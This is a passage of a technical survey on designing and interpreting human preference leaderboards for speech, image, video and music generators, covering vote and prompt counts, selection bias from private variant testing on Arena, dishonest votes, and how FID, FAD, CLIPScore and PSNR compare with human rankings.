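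Squaring the margins also discards their direction. If A wins on posters and B on portraits, a study focused on those two types will find a strong difference even if users have no overall preference. To measure the overall preference, a planner has to weight the types by their real shares. Allocating votes in proportion to those shares is then best, provided that votes are about equally noisy on every type.

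Choosing which models to compare can save more votes. In two simulations by Chiang and colleagues, random pairing needed 54% and 5% more votes than their adaptive rule to reach the same precision. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes choosing the prompts as well as the pairs, using a language model to guide the choice of prompts. This doesn't contradict Lee's proof, which assumes the worst case, where the planner can't know beforehand which prompts matter. The paper reports promising experiments but leaves open how errors in the predictions affect the number of votes needed.

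### Speech in ten Indian languages

For *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven text-to-speech systems from 1,915 native speakers, enough to study how a ranking stabilizes as votes accumulate. The study used 5,357 sentences in Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. Most of the sentences mix in English, as everyday speech in India often does, and about a third contain numerals, formulas or other symbols.

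Candidates for the panel first had to tell a clean recording from a degraded one, then justify their choices on further pairs. Those who passed heard two voices of the same gender and chose A, B, both good or both bad. Once that choice was locked, they compared the same clips on six qualities: intelligibility, expressiveness, voice quality, liveliness, noise and hallucinations (skipped words or unintended sounds).

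| Rank | System | Score | Comparisons | Win rate | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS | 1129 ± 3 | 46,023 | 70% | 10 |
| 2 | ElevenLabs v3 | 1056 ± 2 | 40,800 | 57% | 9 |
| 2 | Sonic 3 | 1051 ± 3 | 33,795 | 56% | 8 |
| 4 | Bulbul v3 beta | 1022 ± 3 | 42,221 | 52% | 9 |
| 5 | Speech 2.8 HD | 994 ± 6 | 7,834 | 47% | 2 |
| 6 | GPT-4o mini TTS | 943 ± 4 | 15,207 | 40% | 5 |
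| 7 | IndicF5 | 806 ± 3 | 42,130 | 19% | 10 |

The scores of systems that support few languages are harder to interpret. Speech 2.8 HD's score covers only two languages, and its rivals may be unusually strong or weak in those two. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers resampled individual votes rather than raters, who each cast about 63 votes on average.

Gemini came first in nine languages and was nearly level with ElevenLabs in Marathi. The order of the next three systems varied by language and across the 16 subject domains. According to the paper, Gemini ranked first in every domain, but Speech 2.8 HD also ranked first on the stress-test sentences, so the two presumably tied there. Several systems tied on tongue twisters.

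The scores also depended on how the text was written. When numbers and formulas were spelled out in words, Speech 2.8 HD scored 1011, about the same as Bulbul's 1013. When the systems had to read the symbols, Speech 2.8 HD fell to 958 and Bulbul rose to 1048, which put it close to Sonic 3 and ElevenLabs. A company that needs a voice to read bills would therefore choose differently from one that needs a voice for stories.

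To find out what drove preferences, Anand and colleagues trained a model to predict each overall vote from the six detailed judgments. It was right 86.1% of the time in five languages it hadn't seen in training. Expressiveness and intelligibility contributed most to its predictions, followed by liveliness and voice quality. Noise and hallucinations contributed less, which they attribute to most systems already doing well on both.

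The high accuracy may be partly due to the order of the questions. Locking the overall vote prevents raters from revising it, but a rater who has just chosen A may then mark A as more expressive to justify the choice. Having different people judge the six qualities would show how strong the link between those qualities and the overall vote is without this effect.

The researchers then took random subsets of raters, refitted the leaderboard and measured the Spearman correlation with the full ranking. To reach a correlation of 0.95, they needed about 100 raters for seven systems and 200 for five. With 200 raters, they also needed about 1,000 sentences for five or seven systems and 500 for three.

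Seven systems need fewer raters than five, probably in large part because of the 0.95 threshold. If two neighbours swap places in a list of seven, the correlation is still 0.96, but one such swap lowers it to 0.90 in a list of five and to 0.50 in a list of three. A ranking of seven could therefore meet the target even if ElevenLabs and Sonic 3 changed places in every subset.

### Why the order settles before the scores

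With 100 raters and seven systems, the confidence intervals were still about 21 points wide on average. A ranking puts two models in the right order if the chance error is smaller than the gap between them, but a precise score needs a small error however large the gap is. If model A is 100 points stronger than model B, A will be ahead after 50 direct votes about 97% of the time, but the confidence interval for the gap will still extend about 100 points either way. If A is only 10 points stronger, it will be ahead 58% of the time.

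A ranking needs far fewer votes when the gaps between systems are large. On the Indian-language leaderboard, only ElevenLabs and Sonic 3 are less than 28 points apart. By the K − 1 rule, separating a 28-point gap among seven systems takes about 9,800 votes. A hundred raters would cast 6,300 votes at the study's average per rater, or 15,000 if each rated all 150 sentences the protocol assigns.

Agreement with a study's own full ranking is also a lenient test, because the subset is part of the full set. If six models were equally good, their ranking would be pure chance, but the ranking from a random half of the votes would still have an average correlation of about 0.6 with the full ranking. Rankings from two separate halves would have an average correlation of zero. The test doesn't detect biases that all the raters share, either.

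Several smaller studies use the same test. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), four annotators' scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the full group's scores on every skill, though style and scene judgments took longer to settle. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) examined a listening test in which people rate several clips on one scale. More than 30 listeners and 30 Hindi utterances always gave a correlation above 0.95. With fewer than 40 of each, adding listeners helped more than adding utterances.

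*WorldJen* applies the test to the number of prompts. Gemini 3 Flash, an AI model, scored videos from six video models, and the researchers converted the scores into wins and losses between the models. They then ranked the models on 500 random subsets of the 50 prompts. The last column below gives the calculated correlation that six equally good models would show by chance.

| Prompts | Average correlation with the full ranking | Subsets with exactly the same order | Correlation for six equal models |
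|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.875 | 13.2% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.944 | 33.2% | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.959 | 39.0% | 0.68 |
| 40 | 0.972 | 54.4% | 0.81 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 100% | 1.00 |

The correlations are well above the chance values, so the broad order is real. The match at 50 prompts is perfect because the only subset of 50 is the full set, so the paper is wrong to cite it as evidence of stability. Even with 40 prompts, the exact order changed almost half the time. Human voters would also disagree with one another, so a human ranking would probably need more prompts than the AI's.

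More votes can't make up for too few prompts. In Lee's MT-Bench data, the variance of win rates between prompts was 0.066. If generators' win rates vary as much, a study with 50 prompts has a standard error of at least √(0.066/50), or 3.6 percentage points, however many people vote. The 95% interval is then at least about 50 Elo points either way. WorldJen's intervals, calculated by resampling its 50 prompts, are similar, at 55 to 69 points.

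### Planning a small study

Suppose a design agency would switch to another image generator only for a gain of at least 50 points. It could plan the study as follows.

1. The agency looks up its smallest useful gap in the table and finds that it needs 515 votes. If it expects ties in 15% of comparisons, it needs 606 comparisons.

2. It then allows for repeat raters. With ten comparisons each and the correlation of 0.05 used earlier, the total rises to about 880 comparisons from 88 people. With 20 each, it rises to about 1,200 from 60 people. For five generators that all meet equally often, these figures would be four times as large. Ranking four pictures at once, as on K-Sort Arena, could reduce the number of screens.

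3. It draws prompts from its own past jobs, in their real proportions, and uses a new one for each comparison if it can afford to. With the MT-Bench variance, fewer than about 140 prompts could never give a 90% chance of detecting a 50-point gap. According to *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025), challenging test material can reveal more differences between systems, but a set of only hard prompts would no longer represent the agency's work.

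4. It runs a pilot of about 50 comparisons to find confusing instructions and measure the tie rate. Lee also uses pilots of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin, so that a 56% win rate in 50 votes implies a study of about 731. But with 28 wins in 50, the true rate could be anywhere from 41% to 70%. A 70% rate would need only 66 votes, and a 50% rate would mean there is nothing to find. The smallest useful gap is a safer basis for the plan.

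5. It fixes the number of votes before starting and tests the result only at the end. Checking ten times along the way and stopping at the first significant result would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%. An agency that wants to stop early needs a test designed for repeated checks.

6. It calculates the interval by resampling raters. If each person voted only once, it can use the binomial test, which gives the probability of such a lopsided result between equal models, or the matching Clopper–Pearson interval. If the interval includes 50%, the agency reports the range of gaps that the votes still allow.

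## Private testing, selective release and dishonest votes

A developer can privately test several versions of its model on an arena and release the top scorer. The score published on the leaderboard will then probably be too high, even if every vote was honest.

### How much a developer gains from luck

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of an image generator, each with a true score of 1200. With about 1,900 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents, each measured score has a standard error of 8 points. The largest of ten chance errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the highest-scoring variant gets about 1212. The apparent gain of 12 points is due to chance.

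The multiplier grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 for two to 1.16 for five, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The number of votes matters more. The best of ten variants appears 17 points better than it is with 1,000 votes per variant, and 5 points better with 10,000.

Variants usually differ in quality as well. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer of ten will score about 20 points above the average variant. It really is better by about 12 of those points, and the other 8 are luck.

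### When fresh votes remove the gain

A publisher removes this gain completely if it scores the released model only on fresh votes, which people cast after the release. If it adds the fresh votes to the old ones, the gain only shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. For the ten equal variants, the results are as follows:

| Votes behind the score | Luck left in the score | Standard error | Chance that the 95% interval misses the true score |
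|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 from testing | 12.3 | 8.0 | 22% |
| 1,900 from testing and 1,900 fresh | 6.2 | 5.7 | 14% |
| 1,900 from testing and 5,700 fresh | 3.1 | 4.0 | 10% |
| 1,900 fresh only | 0 | 8.0 | 5% |

As new votes accumulate, the score from old and new votes combined approaches the true score, but its interval also narrows, so the interval still misses the true score too often. Discarding the old votes would widen the interval only slightly once there are many new ones, from about ±8 to ±9 points with 5,700 new votes. The new votes also have to be collected after the developer has committed to a model, because a developer who swaps variants in response to them is again selecting for lucky results.

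Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, ranked language models on half of the tasks in fixed benchmarks, then rescored them on the other half, which served as fresh data. The first-placed model's score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points across the benchmarks. Private testing adds to this effect.

Xu and colleagues can estimate the inflation because they have every model's results, but outsiders have no such record for private variants. According to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), no fixed correction works, because an outsider sees one submitted score and can't know how many variants were tested to get it. At most, a reader can calculate how many hidden attempts would be enough to explain a lead.

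### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) examined about 2 million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 chat models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more variants on the leaderboard for models that answer questions about pictures. Singh and colleagues concluded that Arena let a few favoured companies test many variants and hide the weaker scores. Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. Arena had helped Cohere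 itself test nine unreleased models in 2025.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives two figures: about 100 points from ten variants in a summary box, and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. For luck alone to produce the 50-point gain, each variant's score would need a standard error of about 27 points, which corresponds to roughly 170 votes. The 100-point gain would require fewer than 30 votes per variant. Arena was waiting for 2,000 votes at the time. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the researchers had simply chosen the spread of the simulated scores, and that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants.

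Arena estimated that picking the best of 50 variants gains 11 points through luck. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, got similar results by resampling Arena votes. The best of 27 variants gained 45 points when models had a median of 163 votes, but only 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median at launch. Arena seems right that luck adds much less than 50 or 100 points, though 10 points can still change the order of close models.

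Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the live site, entering the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different labels. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly pointed out that the intervals overlapped, and a 17-point gap is ordinary when each score has a standard error of about 11. But a developer who can choose between the two scores benefits from this noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably includes a real difference.

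Arena also argued that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this disappointing because developers still choose which model to release after seeing the private scores, so the site rewards them for testing many variants. The public also doesn't see the other variants' scores, which would help people judge a company's work.

The second complaint was that Arena's data was unevenly distributed. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of the data from Arena's comparisons and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of all comparisons, against a maximum of 3.3% for the startup Reka. Arena defended sampling leading models more often and objected that open models' share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source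 models. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' estimate to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The third complaint was that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. Retirement affected about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model keeps its old votes while the mix of prompts changes. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

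### What applies to images and video

Singh and colleagues audited chat models, so their counts of private variants and their data shares don't apply to image or video generators. But publishing only the best of several variants inflates scores for any kind of model, by an amount that depends only on the numbers of variants and votes. This may matter more for video, where some models have few votes. With an interval of ±22 points, like that of the Luma AI model on Arena's text-to-video board in May, the best of ten equally good variants would score 17 points too high.

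The retirement problem probably applies to image models too, because Arena's mix of image prompts changes and a model that it retired earlier has no votes on the newer prompts. Unequal access to data is harder to judge. Image developers can train on human preferences, as chat developers do, but it would take a separate audit to find out how many image prompts and votes each company receives.

### Arena's rules in 2026

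Arena's current policy, dated April 30, 2026, openly allows what Singh and colleagues criticised. A developer can test several unreleased variants at once, each under its own anonymous label, as Arena's capacity allows. Each test runs until the variant has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the results privately, along with conversation data, and removes the variant from the site.

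The public leaderboard lists only models that people can use outside Arena, except that Arena can publish the score of an unreleased model if its developer publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks of the score. The developer must also confirm in writing that the released model will be identical and must keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. Otherwise Arena takes the model off the list until it can test the public version. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test or withhold the score.

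In its 2025 reply, Arena proposed labelling scores from anonymous testing "preliminary" only if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and removing the label after 2,000 fresh votes. The 2026 policy applies the label to every model tested anonymously but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed to remove it. Arena has also cut the minimum number of votes before listing from 2,000 to 1,000, which raises the amount luck adds to the highest of ten scores from about 12 points to 17.

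The label warns readers, but the old votes can still count toward the score. Arena can leave them out, as it did on July 12, 2026, when it recalculated the chat model Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes since July 1. Doing the same for every privately tested model would remove the luck.

Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked. It hasn't adopted two of their other proposals: publishing every private score and setting a public limit on variants, such as three at a time per developer. With that limit, the best of three equally good variants would still gain 0.85 standard errors, more than half as much as the best of ten. Publishing just the number of variants would let readers estimate the gain.

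### Unnamed image models on Arena

In August 2026, Arena visitors noticed an unknown image generator called mona-lisa-1. The Taiwanese outlet ETtoday's *OpenAI神秘模型現身Arena 代號「蒙娜麗莎」疑似GPT Image 2.5新版本* (2026) reported that some of the model's pictures carried an invisible SynthID watermark associated with OpenAI. The watermark was good evidence that OpenAI had made the model, but identifying it as GPT Image 2.5 was a guess. Ten days later, 爱范儿's *最强生图模型要来了？* (2026) described a second model, luna-lisa-alpha, which testers took for a newer version of the first. OpenAI hadn't confirmed it.

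Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* that OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 on September 8, with two models for developers, Sunburst and Flare. Arena listed both that day. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, so it had almost certainly tested them before the release. It remains a guess that either model was mona-lisa-1 or luna-lisa-alpha.

The pattern repeated in October. *GPT-Image-3要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reported that the names aurora-red-alpha, aurora-green-alpha and aurora-blue-alpha briefly appeared in OpenAI's list of models for developers, and that testers then found image models with the same names on Arena. OpenAI hadn't explained them, and the name GPT-Image-3 came from a blogger. One tester found the red version faster and the green one better. 量子位's *OpenAI三款新模型被扒，Fable 5.5都快来了，憋半天就这？* reported that users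 thought blue was the strongest.

The differences in speed suggest that the three labels were separate products, like Sunburst and Flare, rather than variants from which OpenAI would release only the best scorer. A developer that releases all its variants gains nothing from selection. Nobody can tell from the sightings how many other variants OpenAI tested under names that weren't connected with it.

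### Tuning models to voters

Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for a real gain that exists only among Arena's voters. The best-known case is also from Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had entered a customised model, built to "optimize for human preference", and should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and added the downloadable version.

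Singh and colleagues tested how far such tuning might go by training three copies of a small language model on equal amounts of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. On a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gains didn't carry over. Arena objected that an AI judge had decided the 500 comparisons, so the experiment didn't show what would happen with human voters. That is a fair objection about the size of the effect, but Arena's data could still help with Arena's prompts, especially as 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

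A developer of image generators could tune to whatever voters reward, such as attractive faces. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument is sound when a model's customers share the tastes of Arena's visitors. A company can check whether they do by comparing the model's lead over its predecessor on Arena with its lead in a different set of votes. A smaller lead elsewhere, such as MAI-Image-2.6 has on Artificial Analysis, could come from different prompts, raters or luck, but a lead that disappeared would be a warning sign.

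### Dishonest votes and defences against them

A voter who recognises a model can favour it regardless of the picture, out of loyalty or for money. If 2% of a model's votes always went its way, its win rate against equal rivals would rise from 50% to 51%, raising its rating by 7 points. Hiding the names doesn't fully prevent this. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) reports that generators leave consistent visual signatures in their pictures, and that simple ways of masking them reduce image quality. Watermarks help the public recognise AI pictures, but they can also reveal the maker, as in the mona-lisa-1 case.

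Sites defend against dishonest votes mainly by restricting whose votes count and on which prompts. TTS Arena's account-age rule and its use of fixed, first-time lines make it harder for a small group to steer the results. TTS Arena also excludes votes flagged by its anti-fraud system and all votes from quarantined accounts. Artificial Analysis drops a rater's whole session if they fail a planted check, though such checks are better at catching careless raters than careful raters who favour a particular model.

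Any filter for dishonest votes can also remove honest ones. A fan of one model's style may vote for it repeatedly and look much like a cheater. A publisher could report how many votes it discarded and how this changed the ranking, without revealing how it detects fraud.

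## Human rankings against reference-based and text-matching metrics

Automatic metrics score a generator without human raters. The older ones compare its outputs with a set of real examples, with the prompt, or pixel by pixel with another image. Unlike reward models, these older metrics aren't trained on human votes, so researchers have to check separately whether they match people's preferences.

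### Checking a metric against people

System-level agreement compares the metric's ranking of the models with the human one, usually by Spearman correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If a metric swaps first and fourth place in a list of ten, two models are off by three places each, so Σd² is 18 and ρ is 0.89. Kendall's tau, the other common measure, is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

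Pair accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the rater chose the output with the better metric score, and guessing gives 50%. *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (2025), on metrics for image editing, recommends testing metrics on pairs of outputs from the same instruction, because scores for different instructions aren't really comparable.

A metric can rank models well but do little better than chance at predicting which of two images a rater will prefer. Suppose it gives model A's images an average score of 52 and model B's an average of 50, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. Over 1,000 prompts, each average is accurate to about a third of a point, so the metric reliably ranks A first. Raters also prefer A, 60% of the time. On a single prompt, A's image gets the higher score only 56% of the time. If the variation between images is unrelated to what raters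 notice, the metric matches the rater in 0.56 × 0.60 + 0.44 × 0.40, or 51%, of pairs.

A correlation over ten models is also uncertain. A value of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and two unrelated rankings of ten models have a correlation above 0.65 or below −0.65 about one time in 20. Testing 20 metrics on the same ten models can therefore be expected to produce about one correlation that strong by chance.

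Disagreement between raters limits pair accuracy. If 75% of people prefer picture A, a metric can match at most 75% of their votes, by picking A. Two of those people, chosen at random, would agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), so a metric can predict votes better than one rater predicts another. The professional designers who compared phone screens agreed 62.4% of the time, so the best possible metric would have matched between 62% and 75% of their choices, depending on how the disagreement was spread over the pairs. This helps explain why *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) credits PickScore, a scorer trained on votes, with "superhuman accuracy". A scorer can predict votes better than a typical person does without judging pictures any better. Human rankings of systems also contain chance errors, so even a perfect metric would rarely match one exactly.

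### FID and what it measures

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. A program passes every image through Inception-v3, an older image classifier, and records 2,048 numbers (features) for each. It then calculates the mean μ and the covariance Σ, a table of how the features vary together, for the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

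FID = |μ(r) − μ(g)|² + Tr(Σ(r) + Σ(g) − 2 × (Σ(r)Σ(g))^½)

Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries, and lower scores are better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ(r) − μ(g))² + (σ(r) − σ(g))², where σ is the standard deviation. If real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated images have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The first term measures how far the typical generated image is from the typical real one, and the second measures the difference in variety. A model that generated the same perfect photograph every time would have a standard deviation of 0 and a distance of at least 4 from these real images, although people might prefer its photograph in every blind comparison.

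FID ignores the prompt. Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* that a model drawing a cat for every dog prompt and a dog for every cat prompt could have a nearly perfect score. FID also describes a whole set of images, so it has no pair accuracy. The set must be large because the covariance table has about two million distinct entries. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) say in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, typically 50,000.

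FID's features come from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that this can make FID misleading for other material, such as faces.

FID can mislead on ImageNet as well. Yang and colleagues measured real ImageNet photographs that weren't in the reference set and got an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators score below 1.5, which is better than the real photographs, yet people can still easily tell their pictures from photographs. When the researchers trained a generator to minimise FID directly, it reached 0.72. Training toward newer feature extractors gave better-looking pictures but worse FID.

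One proposal is to divide each distance by the one for real photographs and average over six feature extractors, so a score of 1 means as close as real photographs. The improved generator from that work scored 1.89. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the name "Fréchet hacking" for training that lowers a fixed distance but leaves mismatches that the distance's features don't capture.

### FID against votes

Koo and colleagues compared FID, CLIPScore and their own metric, cFreD, with three human rankings of image generators. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and cFreD adds the prompt to the Fréchet distance. The first ranking comes from HPDv2, a collection of human choices among images from nine older generators and real photographs. The second comes from the Parti Prompts Arena, a public site where visitors compared images from four models and which no longer collects votes. The third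 is Artificial Analysis' Elo list of nine newer models, and the researchers ran these models on 1,000 captions from COCO, a set of captioned photographs. The table shows how many pairs of models each metric ordered the same way people did.

| Human ranking | Pairs of models | FID | CLIPScore | cFreD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2, older generators | 45 | 39 (87%) | 7 (16%) | 41 (91%) |
| Parti Prompts Arena, four generators | 6 | 6 (100%) | 3 (50%) | 6 (100%) |
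| Artificial Analysis, newer generators | 36 | 15 (42%) | 17 (47%) | 24 (67%) |

On the newer models, FID's ranking correlated negatively with voters' ranking (Spearman −0.22). FID ranked Stable Diffusion 2.1 first, though voters ranked it seventh, and placed the voters' favourite, FLUX.1 [dev], fifth.

None of the rows is a clean test. For HPDv2 and the Parti Prompts Arena, the researchers used the picture that raters liked most for each prompt as the reference. A model that wins often supplies many of the reference pictures, which biases the Fréchet metrics in its favor. The Parti Prompts ranking is also so short that a random order would match it one time in 24. In the last row, a thousand images are far too few for a stable FID, and the votes came from different prompts. The true agreement on modern generators may therefore be somewhat higher than 42%, but it would have to be much higher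 for the metrics to be useful in ranking them.

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026), a smaller study, collected 459 comparisons of five models on prompts such as "A photo of the face of an accountant". FID, with real face photographs as the reference, ranked DALL-E 3 first, but voters ranked it last for image quality, 308 points behind FLUX.1 [dev], a gap far larger than chance would explain. Some of the disagreement may be because DALL-E 3 generated by far the most ethnically varied faces, which could bring it closer to a varied reference set without making any one face look better.

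In *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025), 30 raters could also hardly tell apart models with different FID scores. Each rater chose the more realistic of two collages ten times. However, these 300 choices could be too few to detect a preference margin of five or six points.

### FAD and the text-to-music study

The Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) applies the same formula to sound, usually with features from VGGish, an audio classifier. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), FAD was the default automatic metric for generated music for most of the field's recent history.

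Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, first tested FAD on deliberately damaged music. For each kind of damage, they made 11 sets of clips, each more damaged than the last, and checked whether the metric put the sets in the right order. They used the results to design the MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD). This metric takes features from MERT, a model trained on unlabelled music, sorts them into clusters and compares how often real and generated music falls into each cluster. Unlike FAD, it doesn't assume that the features follow a bell curve.

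| Damage | Kendall's tau, FAD | Kendall's tau, MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong notes and timing | −0.69 | 0.89 |
| Music generated with a shorter memory of what came before | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Fewer different prompts, so less variety | 0.64 | 0.60 |

FAD mostly improved as the researchers added wrong notes. VGGish, the model FAD uses to represent audio, was built to recognise kinds of sound, such as a piano, not to judge whether the notes are right.

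The researchers then collected human votes, which they had not used to design MAD. They generated instrumental music with seven open systems and paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to compare 2,520 pairs of clips, 120 for each of the 21 pairs of systems. Both clips in a pair came from the same prompt. Raters didn't see the prompt, because FAD doesn't use it and the researchers didn't want votes to depend on how well a clip matched it. The ranking therefore reflects only how good the music sounds.

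Raters judged fidelity (how clear the recording sounds) and musicality (how well composed it seems) separately, with a tie option for each. The two answers matched in 61% of pairs, compared with about 35% expected if they were unrelated, so the qualities are linked but distinct. MusicLDM came third for musicality and sixth for fidelity. The researchers dropped the ties, pooled the two judgments and fitted a Bradley-Terry model.

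| System | Rank by votes | Rank by FAD | Rank by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen Large | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| MusicGen Medium | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| MusicGen Small | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| MusicLDM | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Stable Audio Open | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Riffusion v1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Kendall's tau with the votes | | 0.14 | 0.62 |

FAD put 12 of the 21 pairs of systems in the voters' order, about what guessing would give. MAD got 17 right, and all four of its errors involve Stable Audio Open. Huang and colleagues call MAD's correlation statistically significant, but its p-value is 0.07, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Seven systems are too few to establish much. The bottom four are also within 35 Elo points of each other, and with this many votes each gap is uncertain by roughly 30 or 40 points either way, so even a perfect metric could easily disagree with the human order there.

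Raters agreed only weakly on single clips. Two more raters judged 126 of the pairs, and the researchers report a majority in 88% of cases for musicality and 76% for fidelity. Three raters choosing at random, with the same share of ties, would have reached a majority by this count in about 79% and 75% of cases. Single fidelity votes therefore apparently contained little that any metric could predict, even though 120 votes per pair of systems were enough to show preferences between them.

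The choice of features matters as much as the formula. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* compared 12 systems using 15,600 human choices, half on preference and half on match to the description. It prints the preference strengths beside FAD scores from five feature extractors, which give these Spearman correlations:

| Features behind FAD | Correlation with votes |
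|---|---|
| CLAP, trained on music | 0.85 |
| CLAP, trained on general audio | 0.79 |
| PANN | 0.57 |
| EnCodec | 0.53 |
| VGGish | 0.48 |

CLAP is a model that matches sounds with text. FAD computed with VGGish ranked Suno v3.5 seventh, although it was the listeners' clear favourite. The correlations are higher than those Huang and colleagues found, probably in part because this list includes commercial systems that were well ahead of the rest. With only 12 systems, even the difference between 0.85 and 0.48 could be partly chance.

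The two sets of listeners also disagreed. Riffusion was at least 110 points ahead of both versions of AudioLDM 2 in the 12-system study, but in the study by Huang and colleagues it came last, 14 points behind. Four of the five FAD variants in the 12-system study ranked Riffusion last, which matched the votes in Huang and colleagues' study but not those in the 12-system study.

### CLIPScore and the match to the prompt

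CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give similar lists of numbers to an image and its caption. CLIPScore is the similarity between the numbers for a generated image and those for its prompt, usually multiplied by 100. Unlike FID, it scores one image at a time and needs no real photographs for comparison.

CLIPScore is good at detecting whether the right subject is in the picture but much weaker on how the parts relate, so a red cube on a blue sphere may score about as well as a blue cube on a red sphere for the same prompt. It is also a poor measure of image quality. Among the nine newer models that Koo and colleagues tested, Elo scores ranged over 419 points while CLIPScores ranged only from 30.7 to 31.7, and the voters' favourite, FLUX.1 [dev], had the lowest CLIPScore. In the HPDv2 data, the highest CLIPScore belonged to LAFITE, which people liked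 least. LAFITE's developers used CLIP to train it, which may explain its high score.

The language of the prompt also affects CLIP scores. Klassert and colleagues generated images from German prompts and found that CLIP scored them as closer to the English versions than to the German prompts themselves. In the same study, Playground v2.5 had the highest CLIP similarity in English but came fourth of five when people voted on prompt match. However, the voters' prompt-match scores for the models were too close for 459 comparisons to show that CLIP and the voters disagree.

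Scoring an image by asking questions about it works better on demanding prompts. *T2I-ReasonBench* (2025) compared automatic scores with human scores on 640 images whose prompts require some reasoning, and its question-based score followed the human scores more closely than CLIPScore did. But *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that no metric was best for every type of prompt, and that question-based metrics sometimes did worse than simpler ones.

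### PSNR and SSIM for edited pictures

Image editing provides something to compare with, either the source picture or a target that shows the correct result. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, measures the average squared difference between matching pixels, or MSE:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The 255 in the PSNR formula is the largest value a pixel can have. If every pixel is off by 10, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 decibels. A higher PSNR is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures in small windows, and a score of 1 means the pictures are identical.

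Metrics that compare an edited image with the source or with a reference edit both reward leaving the picture alone. If an instruction says to turn a small sign from red to green, a model that returns the source untouched will get an excellent score on either comparison, while one that changes the sign but shifts everything else by two pixels will do badly. *Evaluating Image Editing with LLMs* (2026) concludes that such metrics can't properly evaluate edits requested in words.

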